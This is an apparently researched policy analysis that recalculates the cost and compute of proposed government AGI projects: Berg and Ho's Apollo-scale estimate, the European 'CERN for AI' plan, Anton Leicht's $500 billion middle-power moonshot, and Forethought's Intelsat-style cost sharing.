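Berg and Ho also said they left out the effect of a huge new buyer on prices. This matters mainly for the first route, in which the government buys new chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip manufacturing is becoming the limit on how fast companies can add compute. If factories are already full, some of the $732 billion would go to outbidding companies for chips they were about to buy, and the country would gain few extra chips.

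Time is a tighter constraint than chips. Developers usually test a new method at several smaller scales before they risk a very large run, and Berg and Ho thought this might partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. The project they describe would scale up by a factor of 500 in under three years. It would have enough compute for intermediate runs, since the first year's 4.3 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in about 34 days at 8-bit speed. But researchers would then need time to study the results and fix problems before the next step, and the 100 days in the footnote leave no time for that.

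Larger projects also take longer to build. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, and that new chip factories take four to five years. It said an AI Manhattan Project might shorten the wait, and xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. But Epoch AI did not expect lead times to shrink enough to prevent a slowdown.

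### What a share of GDP can show

The main objection to Berg and Ho's method is that what the government spent on past projects has no connection to how much compute AGI needs, which could be a tenth of 2 × 10^29 FLOP or a hundred times that figure.

Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of GDP because the wartime program kept needing more money and the government kept providing it, not because anyone chose that share as the right amount to spend on a bomb. According to Stine, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project eventually cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

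The Apollo figure also depends on what it includes. Berg and Ho's 0.8% covers all of NASA's spending, while Stine puts the Apollo program's own peak share at 0.4%, the same as the Manhattan Project's. An estimate based on Apollo alone would use $122 billion a year and reach 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP. Both percentages are peaks. Stine's averages, in 2008 dollars, are $4 billion a year for the Manhattan Project and $7 billion a year for Apollo.

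The best reply is that Berg and Ho were estimating how much compute a government could buy, not how much AGI needs. Nobody knows how much AGI needs, but a government can know roughly how much it could spend in an emergency, and their method converts that amount into FLOP. Anyone with an estimate of what AGI requires can then check whether it falls within the budget. If the requirement is 10^28 FLOP, a project on this scale is far larger than necessary, and if it is 10^31, even Apollo-level spending falls short by a factor of about 50 to 80. The estimate is misleading only if someone takes the most a government could spend to be what AGI would cost.

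Even as a ceiling, the Apollo precedent quickly became outdated. Epoch AI expected the world's AI investment in 2026 to approach a rate equal to 3% of US GDP, nearly four times the Apollo-era share. Private investors supply most of that money in the hope of a return. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that this makes the Manhattan Project a poor guide to the current race, and cites a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. A government starting a project in 2026 would be adding to an investment boom or taking over part of one, which neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project involved.

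An Apollo-sized budget would still be large next to any one lab's. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's compute spending reached a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion over the year. The government's $244 billion a year would be 2.7 times those two figures combined.

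### The end-2027 date as of late 2026

Chips have arrived faster than Berg and Ho expected. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and new capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which implies a total of roughly 53 million by the end of 2026. If 72% of those are in the United States, the country would have about 38 million, well above the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027.

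They counted only Nvidia's chips, which make up just over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. By that count, the United States would pass 27 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. The totals are uncertain, and delivered chips can take months to come online. Liang's (2026) figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* imply that about 44 million will be in operation worldwide by July 2026, which is above the sales trend for that date.

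A 100-day training run would have to start by late September 2027 to finish by the end of that year. By then the United States could have about 60 million H100-equivalents in operation, and a run on 27 million would use a little under half of them.

No single site comes close to that size. The largest now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI projects that the largest at the start of 2028 will have 3.7 million, enough for a 100-day run of about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP. Berg and Ho considered a centralized run needing 7.4 GW, mainly as a worst case for the power supply. Epoch AI (2026) reports that gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so a site of that size started now would almost certainly miss the date. The project would have to link dozens of existing data centers into one training run, at a scale nobody has tried.

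Enough chips will therefore probably exist for a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run by the end of 2027, but the government would have to take control of them within about nine months and make them work together. Congress has not funded any such project.

The first route, in which the government buys its own chips, can no longer meet the date. If Congress funded it from January 2027 at $244 billion a year, and prices kept falling as Berg and Ho assumed, three years of purchases would provide enough chips for a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP around the end of 2029. By then, private developers would have reached about 3 × 10^29 FLOP if their largest training runs had grown fourfold a year from Grok 3.

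## The €30-35 billion "CERN for AI" (2024-2025)

*CERN for AI* (2024) proposed a publicly funded European laboratory that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. Its budget is the most fully itemized one for an actual institution, whereas Berg and Ho put everything other than hardware into a single 20% share of spending.

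The goal was trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning models that are safe, reliable and accountable. It was not explicitly AGI. Juijn and colleagues advised against trying to beat American companies at their own methods. They wanted 3 to 10 research programs on neglected approaches, such as systems that can be mathematically proven safe. But they also wanted the laboratory's computing infrastructure to be competitive with that of the leading private companies by 2026, which accounts for most of the cost. They argued that any promising approach would eventually need to be scaled up, that good researchers go where the compute is, and that pursuing several approaches in parallel takes more compute than pursuing one.

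The proposal set the size at 200,000 GB200 superchips, Nvidia modules that each contain two AI chips, and justified it by what rivals were buying. OpenAI and xAI each expected to have a campus with 100,000 GB200s by 2025, and Google had ordered at least 400,000. The EU's eight public supercomputers had a total of about 32,000 AI chips, most of them older models.

### The budget line by line

Juijn and colleagues listed their assumptions in a footnote and their results in a chart. The table recalculates each line from the footnote.

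| Item | Assumptions | Recalculated | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 | €13.00 billion | €13 billion |
| Interconnect | 28% of chip cost within racks, 15% between racks | €5.59 billion | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 MW at €14 million per MW | €6.58 billion | €6.5 billion |
| Electricity | 470 MW, 80% load, 1.25 overhead, €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €0.86 billion | €1.5 billion |
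| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.50 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Other operating costs | stated as a total | €1.00 billion | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.53 billion | €31.5 billion |

The total matches the chart only because interconnect comes to about €0.6 billion more than the chart shows and electricity to about €0.6 billion less. If the 15% markup applies to the cost of chips and racks together, interconnect rises to €6.1 billion and the total to €32.1 billion.

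The 80% load and the 1.25 overhead for cooling cancel out, so the laboratory draws 470 MW on average and uses 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in three years. That would cost €1.5 billion only at about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price may be closer to the truth, because *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a European Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China.

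The 470 MW figure looks too low. Stargate Abilene, which has almost exactly as many H100-equivalents as CFG's cluster, needs 824 MW before cooling. At 824 MW, CFG's price per megawatt would put the cost of buildings at €11.5 billion instead of €6.6 billion and raise the total to about €37 billion.

That is probably too pessimistic, since Abilene's total capital cost is known to be about $31.2 billion, or €27.4 billion at the exchange rate McNeil used. CFG's three capital lines add up to €25.2 billion, only 8% less. With Abilene's capital cost and power use, and CFG's figures for everything else, the three-year total is about €34.4 billion, just inside the published range, which is a good result for a budget drawn up before such a site existed.

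The budget has no separate line for security. Juijn and colleagues wanted the most sensitive research protected against organized cybercrime and, in some respects, against capable state agencies. They proposed inspections, restricted access to model weights and a program to detect insider threats. The €1 billion for other operating costs would have to pay for these measures, as well as for data center maintenance and governance.

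### What the cluster could train

Nvidia rates a GB200 superchip at about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, five times an H100, so 200,000 of them are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is roughly nine times Grok 3's training compute and a third of the compute for the reference budget's run. With 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

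A run of that size would need every chip the laboratory owned. CFG's plan allows up to five campuses, linked by fast connections, and all of them would have to work as one cluster while the other research programs waited. A single campus with 40,000 superchips could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Juijn and colleagues judged that this would match the models the leading companies were then developing, and they were right, as Grok 3 used a little over half as much. If ten programs shared all the laboratory's chips equally, each would have 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as xAI's Colossus cluster had in September 2024.

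### Who would pay, and for how long

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a second CFG report published in January, kept the estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion and assigned about €25 billion of it to data centers. It called for most of the money to be committed up front, so that the laboratory could order chips and hire with confidence. That money would come from the EU budget, member governments and private partners such as data center operators and drug companies. Smaller, less predictable sums would come from companies that sponsored particular programs, licensed the laboratory's models or rented its spare chips. The report gives no amount for any of these sources.

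The EU budget could not easily supply much of this money. Juijn and colleagues noted that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, has about €95 billion for seven years, or less than €14 billion a year, while their laboratory would need more than €10 billion a year. They considered it unrealistic to move that much within the existing budget. They discussed two alternatives, joint borrowing, as during the COVID-19 pandemic, and pooling money from the Commission, governments and companies. Because a loan has to be repaid, they concluded that the laboratory would have to be designed to pay for itself.

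They also proposed renting the chips to companies and academics if the research failed. This fallback looks better now than it did in 2024. OpenAI paid roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent for a year of computing in 2025. At that price, a fully rented cluster would bring in about €13 billion a year, more than the laboratory's average annual cost. But the laboratory couldn't use the chips while they were rented out, and the income depends on a shortage that may not last.

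The second report added to the plan a research-funding agency modeled on ARPA, the US defense agency that funded the precursor of the internet. The new agency's directors would pay universities and companies as well as run teams in-house. The original budget has no line for grants, and the total did not change.

Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledged that the money covers only the first three years and "cannot sustain operations indefinitely". They put the average life of AI chips at four years. Replacing the chips and interconnect on that schedule, at the original prices, would cost about €4.6 billion a year. Staff, electricity and other operating costs would add €2.1 billion, so the laboratory would need almost €7 billion a year after the first three.

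That would not keep it competitive. If compute per dollar improves by 25% a year, spending the same €18.6 billion on chips and interconnect after four years would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power as the first purchase. Companies that only doubled their clusters every year would have 16 times as much as they started with.

### A fixed budget and a moving rival

CFG's cluster would have been very large when CFG proposed it, but the table shows how quickly rivals passed it. The figures for existing and projected capacity come from Epoch AI, except the last OpenAI figure, which assumes that OpenAI's capacity grew as fast in 2026 as the world's total.

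| Comparison | H100-equivalents | CFG's cluster as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute, start of 2025 | 400,000 | 250% |
| One OpenAI or xAI campus, as planned for 2025 | 500,000 | 200% |
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 59% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.475 million | 68% |
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | about 4.5 million | 22% |
| Largest site projected for the start of 2028 | 3.7 million | 27% |

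OpenAI's spending leads to a similar result. The $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026 would bring it to 3.4 million to 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, depending on how much of the rise in rental prices it paid. At the same prices, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for 2 million to 2.7 million. So if Europe had built CFG's laboratory on time, it would have ended 2026 with roughly the computing power of one OpenAI site.

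Whether that counts as failure depends on what the compute is for. A laboratory working on neglected methods can do useful research with a fifth of OpenAI's chips. Petropoulos and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a strong model built with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer doesn't always win. By then they had also softened the goal, saying the laboratory should be able to advance the most capable systems "one day", even if not at the start.

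But the case for spending €30 billion rather than €3 billion depended on the laboratory keeping up with its rivals. Juijn and colleagues had argued that AI is a winner-takes-most market, in which a slightly worse model may find almost no users, so an underfunded effort was less likely to pay off than a very large one. By that reasoning, a laboratory that is competitive for a year and then falls behind is a poor investment. Yet the budget contains nothing for expansion, even though they knew that rivals were planning much larger clusters. They expected one of these, planned for 2028 to 2030, to train models with 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP, about 30 to 300 times what their own cluster could perform in 100 days.

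Reddel and Pataki warned in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (September 2024) that catching up would cost more the longer the EU waited. Repeating CFG's method gives a rough estimate of the increase. CFG's target was twice the size of the campuses that OpenAI and xAI expected to have the following year. The equivalent target in December 2026 is 7.4 million H100-equivalents, twice the 3.7 million projected for the largest site at the start of 2028. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. If a dollar buys 25% more computing by the time Europe places its orders, the cluster would cost about $190 billion (€166 billion). Adding electricity for a site as power-hungry as Colossus 2, and leaving CFG's staff and other costs unchanged, brings the three-year total to about €180 billion, nearly six times the original budget.

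A government could choose an easier target, such as a site twice the size of the largest one operating today. That would take about 3 million H100-equivalents and cost about €93 billion over three years. But construction would take two years, and the leading companies would be well ahead again before the site opened.

The €180 billion estimate implies that costs grow about 2.4-fold a year. The Centre for Future Generations' own later policy note, *Frontier AI initiative*, puts growth in the cost of developing a frontier model at 3.5-fold a year, which would turn €31.5 billion into about €390 billion in two years. That is too high for the same laboratory, because the rate applies to the cost of one model, and a larger cluster doesn't need proportionally more staff.

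The original budget also looks less inadequate when compared with the cost of a single model. The same note cites an Epoch AI estimate that, from 2027, only organizations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. A 100-day run on CFG's entire cluster has an amortized capital cost of about €1.7 billion, so the laboratory could still afford an occasional run at that cost. It would have far less money than its rivals for experiments, failed runs and serving users.

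### What Europe has funded instead

Europe has since split CFG's plan into two much looser pieces. The computing is supposed to come from "gigafactories", large AI data centers that consortia will build and operate. Pataki told Science|Business that these were the right way to build a CERN for AI. McNeil reported that in July 2026 the EU offered €10 billion for seven of them and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion is close to CFG's budget, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) put the amount committed at only about €1 billion.

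Each gigafactory should have at least 100,000 advanced chips. CFG's capital budget is about €63,000 per chip for 400,000 chips, and at that price seven gigafactories would cost €44 billion. The gigafactories would also serve many customers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026), the EU body running the tender, plans to buy computing time from the operators alongside participating countries and make it available to public and private users.

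The research was to go to a European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in early 2026. CFG endorsed it and called it the world's best-funded nonprofit AI initiative. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which appears to be the same project under a new name, started on December 2, 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names seven founding countries: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory.

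Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab has initial funding of more than €1 billion, about 3% of CFG's budget, and is expected to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which is weaker evidence because AI agents wrote the summary, puts the computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. That is enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously, compared with the 400,000 chips in CFG's plan.

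## Anton Leicht's $500 billion project for middle powers (2026)

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that competing with the leading American labs would cost about $500 billion over four years. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it for "middle powers", the countries with large economies or important technology other than the United States and China. Six months later, in December 2026, seven European governments launched a laboratory with initial funding of a little over €1 billion.

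Leicht was responding to a sudden loss of access to Claude Fable 5, then the leading AI model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Leicht believed that the administration had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had hardly considered its allies. He reasoned that if the best models bring decisive economic and military advantages, and Washington can withdraw access to them this casually, a country that wants to be safe has to own one.

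This was a change of emphasis for Leicht. In February, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. Leicht still preferred that strategy in June, with the $500 billion project as a fallback if the United States proves too unreliable.

Leicht warned that "my numbers might be off by a lot" and was confident only of the order of magnitude. He invited readers to take the essay either as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum showing that the idea could never work, and concluded that none of it would happen in the real world. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast, he said that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share. There is little sign that he inflated the total to strengthen the case against trying.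 The largest item is fairly close to market prices, and the electricity estimate is much too low.

The coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would welcome the UK, Japan and South Korea, but doubted that they would risk their security ties with Washington. The goal is to match the best American models, which he thought might take two years from launch. He set no FLOP target and did not say whether such a model would be an AGI.

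### The budget and its total

Leicht gives the amounts in different parts of the essay and does not total them. They add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, so his round figure of $500 billion is a fair summary.

| Item | What it covers | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in "somewhat secure" buildings | $275-300 billion |
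| Political support | electricity subsidies, dividends, payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | about 3,000 people at frontier-lab pay | $65 billion |
| Interim compute | rented chips and repurposed public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Existing firms | roughly half of the coalition's AI sector | $25 billion |
| Grid and generation | grid improvements and some new power plants | $10 billion |
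| Electricity | running the data centers | $3 billion |
| Foreign AI agents | American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | | $486-511 billion |

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Each GB200 superchip in the CERN for AI budget contains two Blackwell chips and counts as five H100-equivalents, so one Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 and Leicht's 3 million count as 7.5 million. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, 2.5 times as much as the reference budget's cluster.

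Yet the project costs more than four and a half times as much as the reference budget. The gap is roughly $380 billion to $400 billion. Extra chips account for $135 billion of it at the reference budget's price of $30,000 per H100-equivalent, and Leicht's higher price per chip adds another $50 billion to $75 billion. The remaining $194 billion or so goes on staff, acquisitions, political support and other smaller lines, and is unrelated to the size of the cluster. These lines make up more than 40% of Leicht's total, while staff and electricity are only 16% of the reference budget.

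The same difference appears in the total budget per H100-equivalent, which is about $36,000 for both the reference budget and the CERN for AI proposal, about $43,000 for Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale project, and between $65,000 and $68,000 for Leicht's. Leicht was pricing a new organization that has to buy its way into an industry despite American opposition, whereas Berg and Ho assumed a willing government in the country that already has most of the chips.

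### Testing the lines against market prices

The chip line works out to $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the data center. The same computing power would cost about $77,000 to $80,000 at the rates paid for Stargate Abilene and Colossus 2, so Leicht allows a premium of 14% to 31%. He included it because the project would have no experience building data centers and would have to pay extra for people who do, and because other buyers are already competing for chips. He later told his interviewer, Reed (2026), that 3 million chips were not simply available to buy, and that the project might have to buy out other customers' contracts.

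The premium looks modest for a buyer with those handicaps, but it is calculated as if the project bought everything at 2026 prices. If the project spread its purchases evenly over four years, and a dollar bought 25% more computing each year, the same capacity would cost about $177 billion at market prices, and Leicht's figure would include a premium of 55% to 70%. The real premium is probably between these two estimates, because a project that wants a frontier model within two years can't wait for the cheapest chips.

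Finding enough chips would be easier than getting the US government to let Nvidia sell them. If the coalition bought 7.5 million H100-equivalents in a single year, it would take a little under a quarter of what the world is likely to add in 2026. If it spread the purchase over four years, it would take about 6% of that amount each year. To secure US permission, Leicht proposed a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. If the threat failed, $300 billion would not buy the chips, and the budget has no contingency for that.

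The clearest error is the $3 billion Leicht budgeted for electricity. He expected the data centers to need 5 to 6 GW. Running day and night for four years, they would use 175 billion to 210 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $12 billion to $15 billion at the reference budget's 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, $3 billion would last 10 to 12 months. The chips will not all be running from the first day, but even if capacity rose steadily from zero over the four years, the electricity would cost $6 billion to $7 billion. At the 12 euro cents per kilowatt-hour implied by the CERN for AI chart, four years at full capacity would cost $25 billion to $29 billion.

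The power estimate may be slightly low. At Abilene's rate, 3 million Blackwell chips would draw about 6.1 GW before cooling. Still, four full years of power at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the total cost by only about 2%.

The $25 billion for interim compute has to last until the first data centers are ready, and Leicht estimated that a large one would take 18 to 24 months. He based the $25 billion figure on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic was paying to rent the Colossus cluster, and at that rate the money would last 20 months. Verdict, a business news site, reported that either side can end Anthropic's arrangement with 90 days' notice, a weakness that the coalition's arrangement would probably share.

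Short-term compute rental has also become a much bigger business since Leicht wrote. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. At that rate, Leicht's $25 billion would pay for 15 months of what one lab rents to supplement its long-term contracts. He hoped to offer researchers more computing power for experiments than a major lab could, which would require much more than $25 billion or a later start.

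### Whether political support is a cost of the project

Leicht's second-largest line is $80 billion for political support, and no other estimate has a comparable item. He expected governments to lose enthusiasm as AI became less popular with voters, and the United States to tempt individual members to leave. The money would hold down electricity prices for households and industry, compensate people harmed by the project, and pay the regions that hosted its data centers. Leicht called it "a package of bribes", but said that some governments were already considering similar spending and that it was modest next to what they had spent on Covid and the energy crisis.

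Some of this belongs in the budget. If a 5 GW project pushes up local electricity prices, compensating its neighbors is part of the cost of building it. American projects face local opposition too, so the estimates for a US project probably leave out a similar cost. Most of the rest is a transfer from taxpayers to other citizens, which uses up no chips, power or labor. Any part that governments would have spent anyway is not an extra cost.

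A treasury deciding how much to borrow should include the whole $80 billion for political support, because the project could collapse without it. It is better to leave that money out when comparing the project with other estimates. Leicht's project then costs $415 billion to $443 billion, with four full years of electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### One American lab as the benchmark

Leicht based the project's size, and so most of its cost, on a single guess, that it would need as much compute as one major American lab had scheduled. The project would serve far fewer customers than that lab but might need more chips for research, and he expected the labs to schedule more compute. He therefore treated 3 million chips as a minimum. He did not name the lab or show how he reached the number.

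The benchmark may already have been low when Leicht chose it. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That contract alone could supply nearly all the power in Leicht's plan, and Anthropic had other suppliers.

Since then, Anthropic has had to disclose its commitments to sell shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added up the amounts in Anthropic's October filing, which gave no overall total. An amendment on November 2 gave a total of $895.4 billion, and another on November 10 raised it slightly. The table combines the two amendments, as reported in two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s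 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| All commitments, through 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| Portion falling before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Portion due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Portion that is conditional or that a party can end (November 2) | $213.8 billion |
| Further payments with no fixed amount, outside the total (November 2) | $150-175 billion |

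The headline total is nearly twice Leicht's budget, but it covers almost 20 years. The fair comparison is with the $451.6 billion that falls before the end of 2030, a little over four years away. Excluding spending on things other than compute makes almost no difference, because Anthropic says "substantially all" of the money relates to compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The money includes at least $276 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

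Separating spending on research from spending on customer service matters more, because Leicht expected his project to save money by having few customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers. A lab without customers could therefore have saved at most a third of that spending. If that split lasted until 2030, more than $300 billion of Anthropic's commitments would go to research and development. Leicht's four computing costs (chips, interim rental, grid and electricity) total $313 billion to $338 billion.

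That is remarkably close for a guess, but the match is partly luck because the two sums buy different things. Anthropic mostly rents its compute, so its payments include its suppliers' profits and it may own little at the end, while the coalition would own its chips. Serving customers may also take up a larger share of Anthropic's compute as its sales grow. $213.8 billion of the commitments may never turn into capacity, since some depend on suppliers finding financing, sites or permits. If all of that was due before 2031 and none of it went ahead, the firm commitments for the period would be about $234 billion.

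The larger problem, as with the CERN for AI budget, is that rival labs keep growing. After September 2027, Anthropic's existing commitments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, compared with $78 billion to $85 billion a year for the computing lines in Leicht's budget. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before 2030. OpenAI's fleet may reach about 4.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and if it only doubled each year, it would pass 7.5 million in the autumn of 2027. In that case, a coalition that finished its four-year build in 2030 would have the computing capacity OpenAI had three years earlier.

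Matching a rival at least gives a concrete number based on real contracts, unlike using a share of GDP or a trend line. Leicht seems to recognize that this number goes out of date quickly, since he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

A private lab can also fund its growth by borrowing against expected revenue. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing behind its buildout. Leicht's coalition would have no customer revenue to borrow against, and he expected treasuries to cover most of the cost for the first four years.

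### Whether a cheaper follower would be enough

Leicht argued that a cheaper project to build a "fast follower" would be worthless for his purposes. A fast follower is a developer that stays some months behind the best models, as Chinese companies and France's Mistral have tried to do. If the United States restricts its best models and those models determine which countries are powerful, a country with the second-best models is still at the mercy of the United States. If the United States keeps selling its best models, the country can buy them and avoid the cost of building its own.

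He also doubted that a developer could follow the leading labs cheaply. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that a developer that does all its own research, only more slowly, needs almost as much money and talent as a leading lab and ends up with a product that nobody has a reason to prefer. A developer that copies the leaders can spend much less, because it studies their models and may distill them, which means training its own model on their outputs. But this works only while outsiders can use the leading models, so the copier would fall behind if it lost access, which is the situation it was meant to insure against. The leaders would also have better AI agents to speed up their research, which would widen the gap.

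Brookings took nearly the opposite view in September. Middle powers can already get Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at very little cost. These models are close to the frontier, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. Brookings would rather middle powers focus on AI for robots, factories and critical infrastructure, where their industries are strong, and adapt whichever foreign models are safe and cheap enough.

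Brookings put the cost of that industrial program at several hundred billion dollars over several years, covering energy, semiconductors and deployment as well as compute and models, and acknowledged that European and national funds can plausibly supply only tens of billions. Brookings and Leicht therefore disagree less about how much to spend than about what to buy. An industrial program leaves something useful behind even if it falls short, whereas Leicht thought a frontier project that missed the frontier would not be worth having.

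The case for the project depends mainly on how much a lead of a few months is worth. Leicht expected the lead to compound, as each improvement helped its owner make the next one sooner. Yet he conceded in the interview that it might matter little at first. If one country discovers a new material a few months before another, but both need two years to manufacture anything with it, the head start makes little difference. If that holds for most industries, a near-frontier model is a good substitute and $500 billion is a poor use of money. The case for the full project gets stronger as AI speeds up manufacturing and research, or as the gap lengthens to the 12 months he considered realistic.

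Leicht's choice between total lockout and open access also leaves out temporary interruptions like the Fable 5 controls, which had just cut off Americans along with everyone else. During such an interruption, a model from six months earlier would usually be good enough for a hospital or a bank. A government can keep downloaded weights on its own chips, where neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw them. Leicht granted that followers offer secure access in fields where the frontier doesn't matter, and favored encouraging them through ordinary economic policy. That could be enough insurance against short interruptions. Even the CERN for AI laboratory, at about $36 billion, would cost only a fourteenth of his project.

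In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj accepted Leicht's assumptions but questioned the order of the steps. Middle powers control several things that American AI depends on, including Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. Guywj suggested that the same coalition could first pool these to bargain for guaranteed access to American models. This would save the $500 billion if it worked, and the alliance could still build its own models if it didn't. Guywj admitted that the Netherlands has gained almost no leverage from its lithography monopoly, because the United States can retaliate over defense, finance and trade, but thought that a bloc might do better than one country.

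Bargaining first costs money if it fails, since the project gets more expensive in the meantime. If the attempt takes a year and Leicht is right about the cost of delay, the coalition pays either nothing or $700 billion, instead of a certain $500 billion. It comes out ahead on average if the chance of success is above about 29%, or about 17% for a six-month attempt. Those thresholds are low, but the calculation leaves out one risk. Leicht's plan relies on the same machines and memory chips to stop Washington from blocking the sale of Nvidia's processors. If the United States used the months of bargaining to find other suppliers or win over individual members, the coalition would have less leverage over Washington when it started building.

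## How multinational proposals would divide the bill

Several governments would have to pay for a project the size of Leicht's, and they would have to agree on each member's share before ordering any chips. The formula they choose can change one country's bill by hundreds of billions of dollars. It also affects who controls the finished AGI, because some formulas give more votes to members that pay more.

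### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, gives exact percentage shares. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and ban frontier AI training outside the project.

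A founder's ownership share would determine how much it pays and how many votes it has. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, though Forethought did not specify how those eight would divide their share. Governments, companies and individuals that join later could buy another 23% in stages, but only governments would get votes. The remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission. These countries would split half of it equally and half by population.

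Forethought did not say who pays for the reserved 10%. If nobody does, the owners of the other 90% have to cover the whole cost, so each pays about 11% more than its equity percentage of the total. The table applies the formula to a $1 trillion project.

| | Equity | Bill if owners pay for all equity | Bill if the reserved 10% is free | Share of early calls for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | $578 billion | 78% |
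| Other eight founders | 15% | $150 billion | $167 billion | 22% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | $100 billion | nothing | none |
| Later buyers | 23% | $230 billion | $256 billion | none |

The last column assumes that nobody has yet bought any of the 23%. The founders, who together hold 67% of the equity, then have to supply all the money, so the US pays 52/67 of each capital call.

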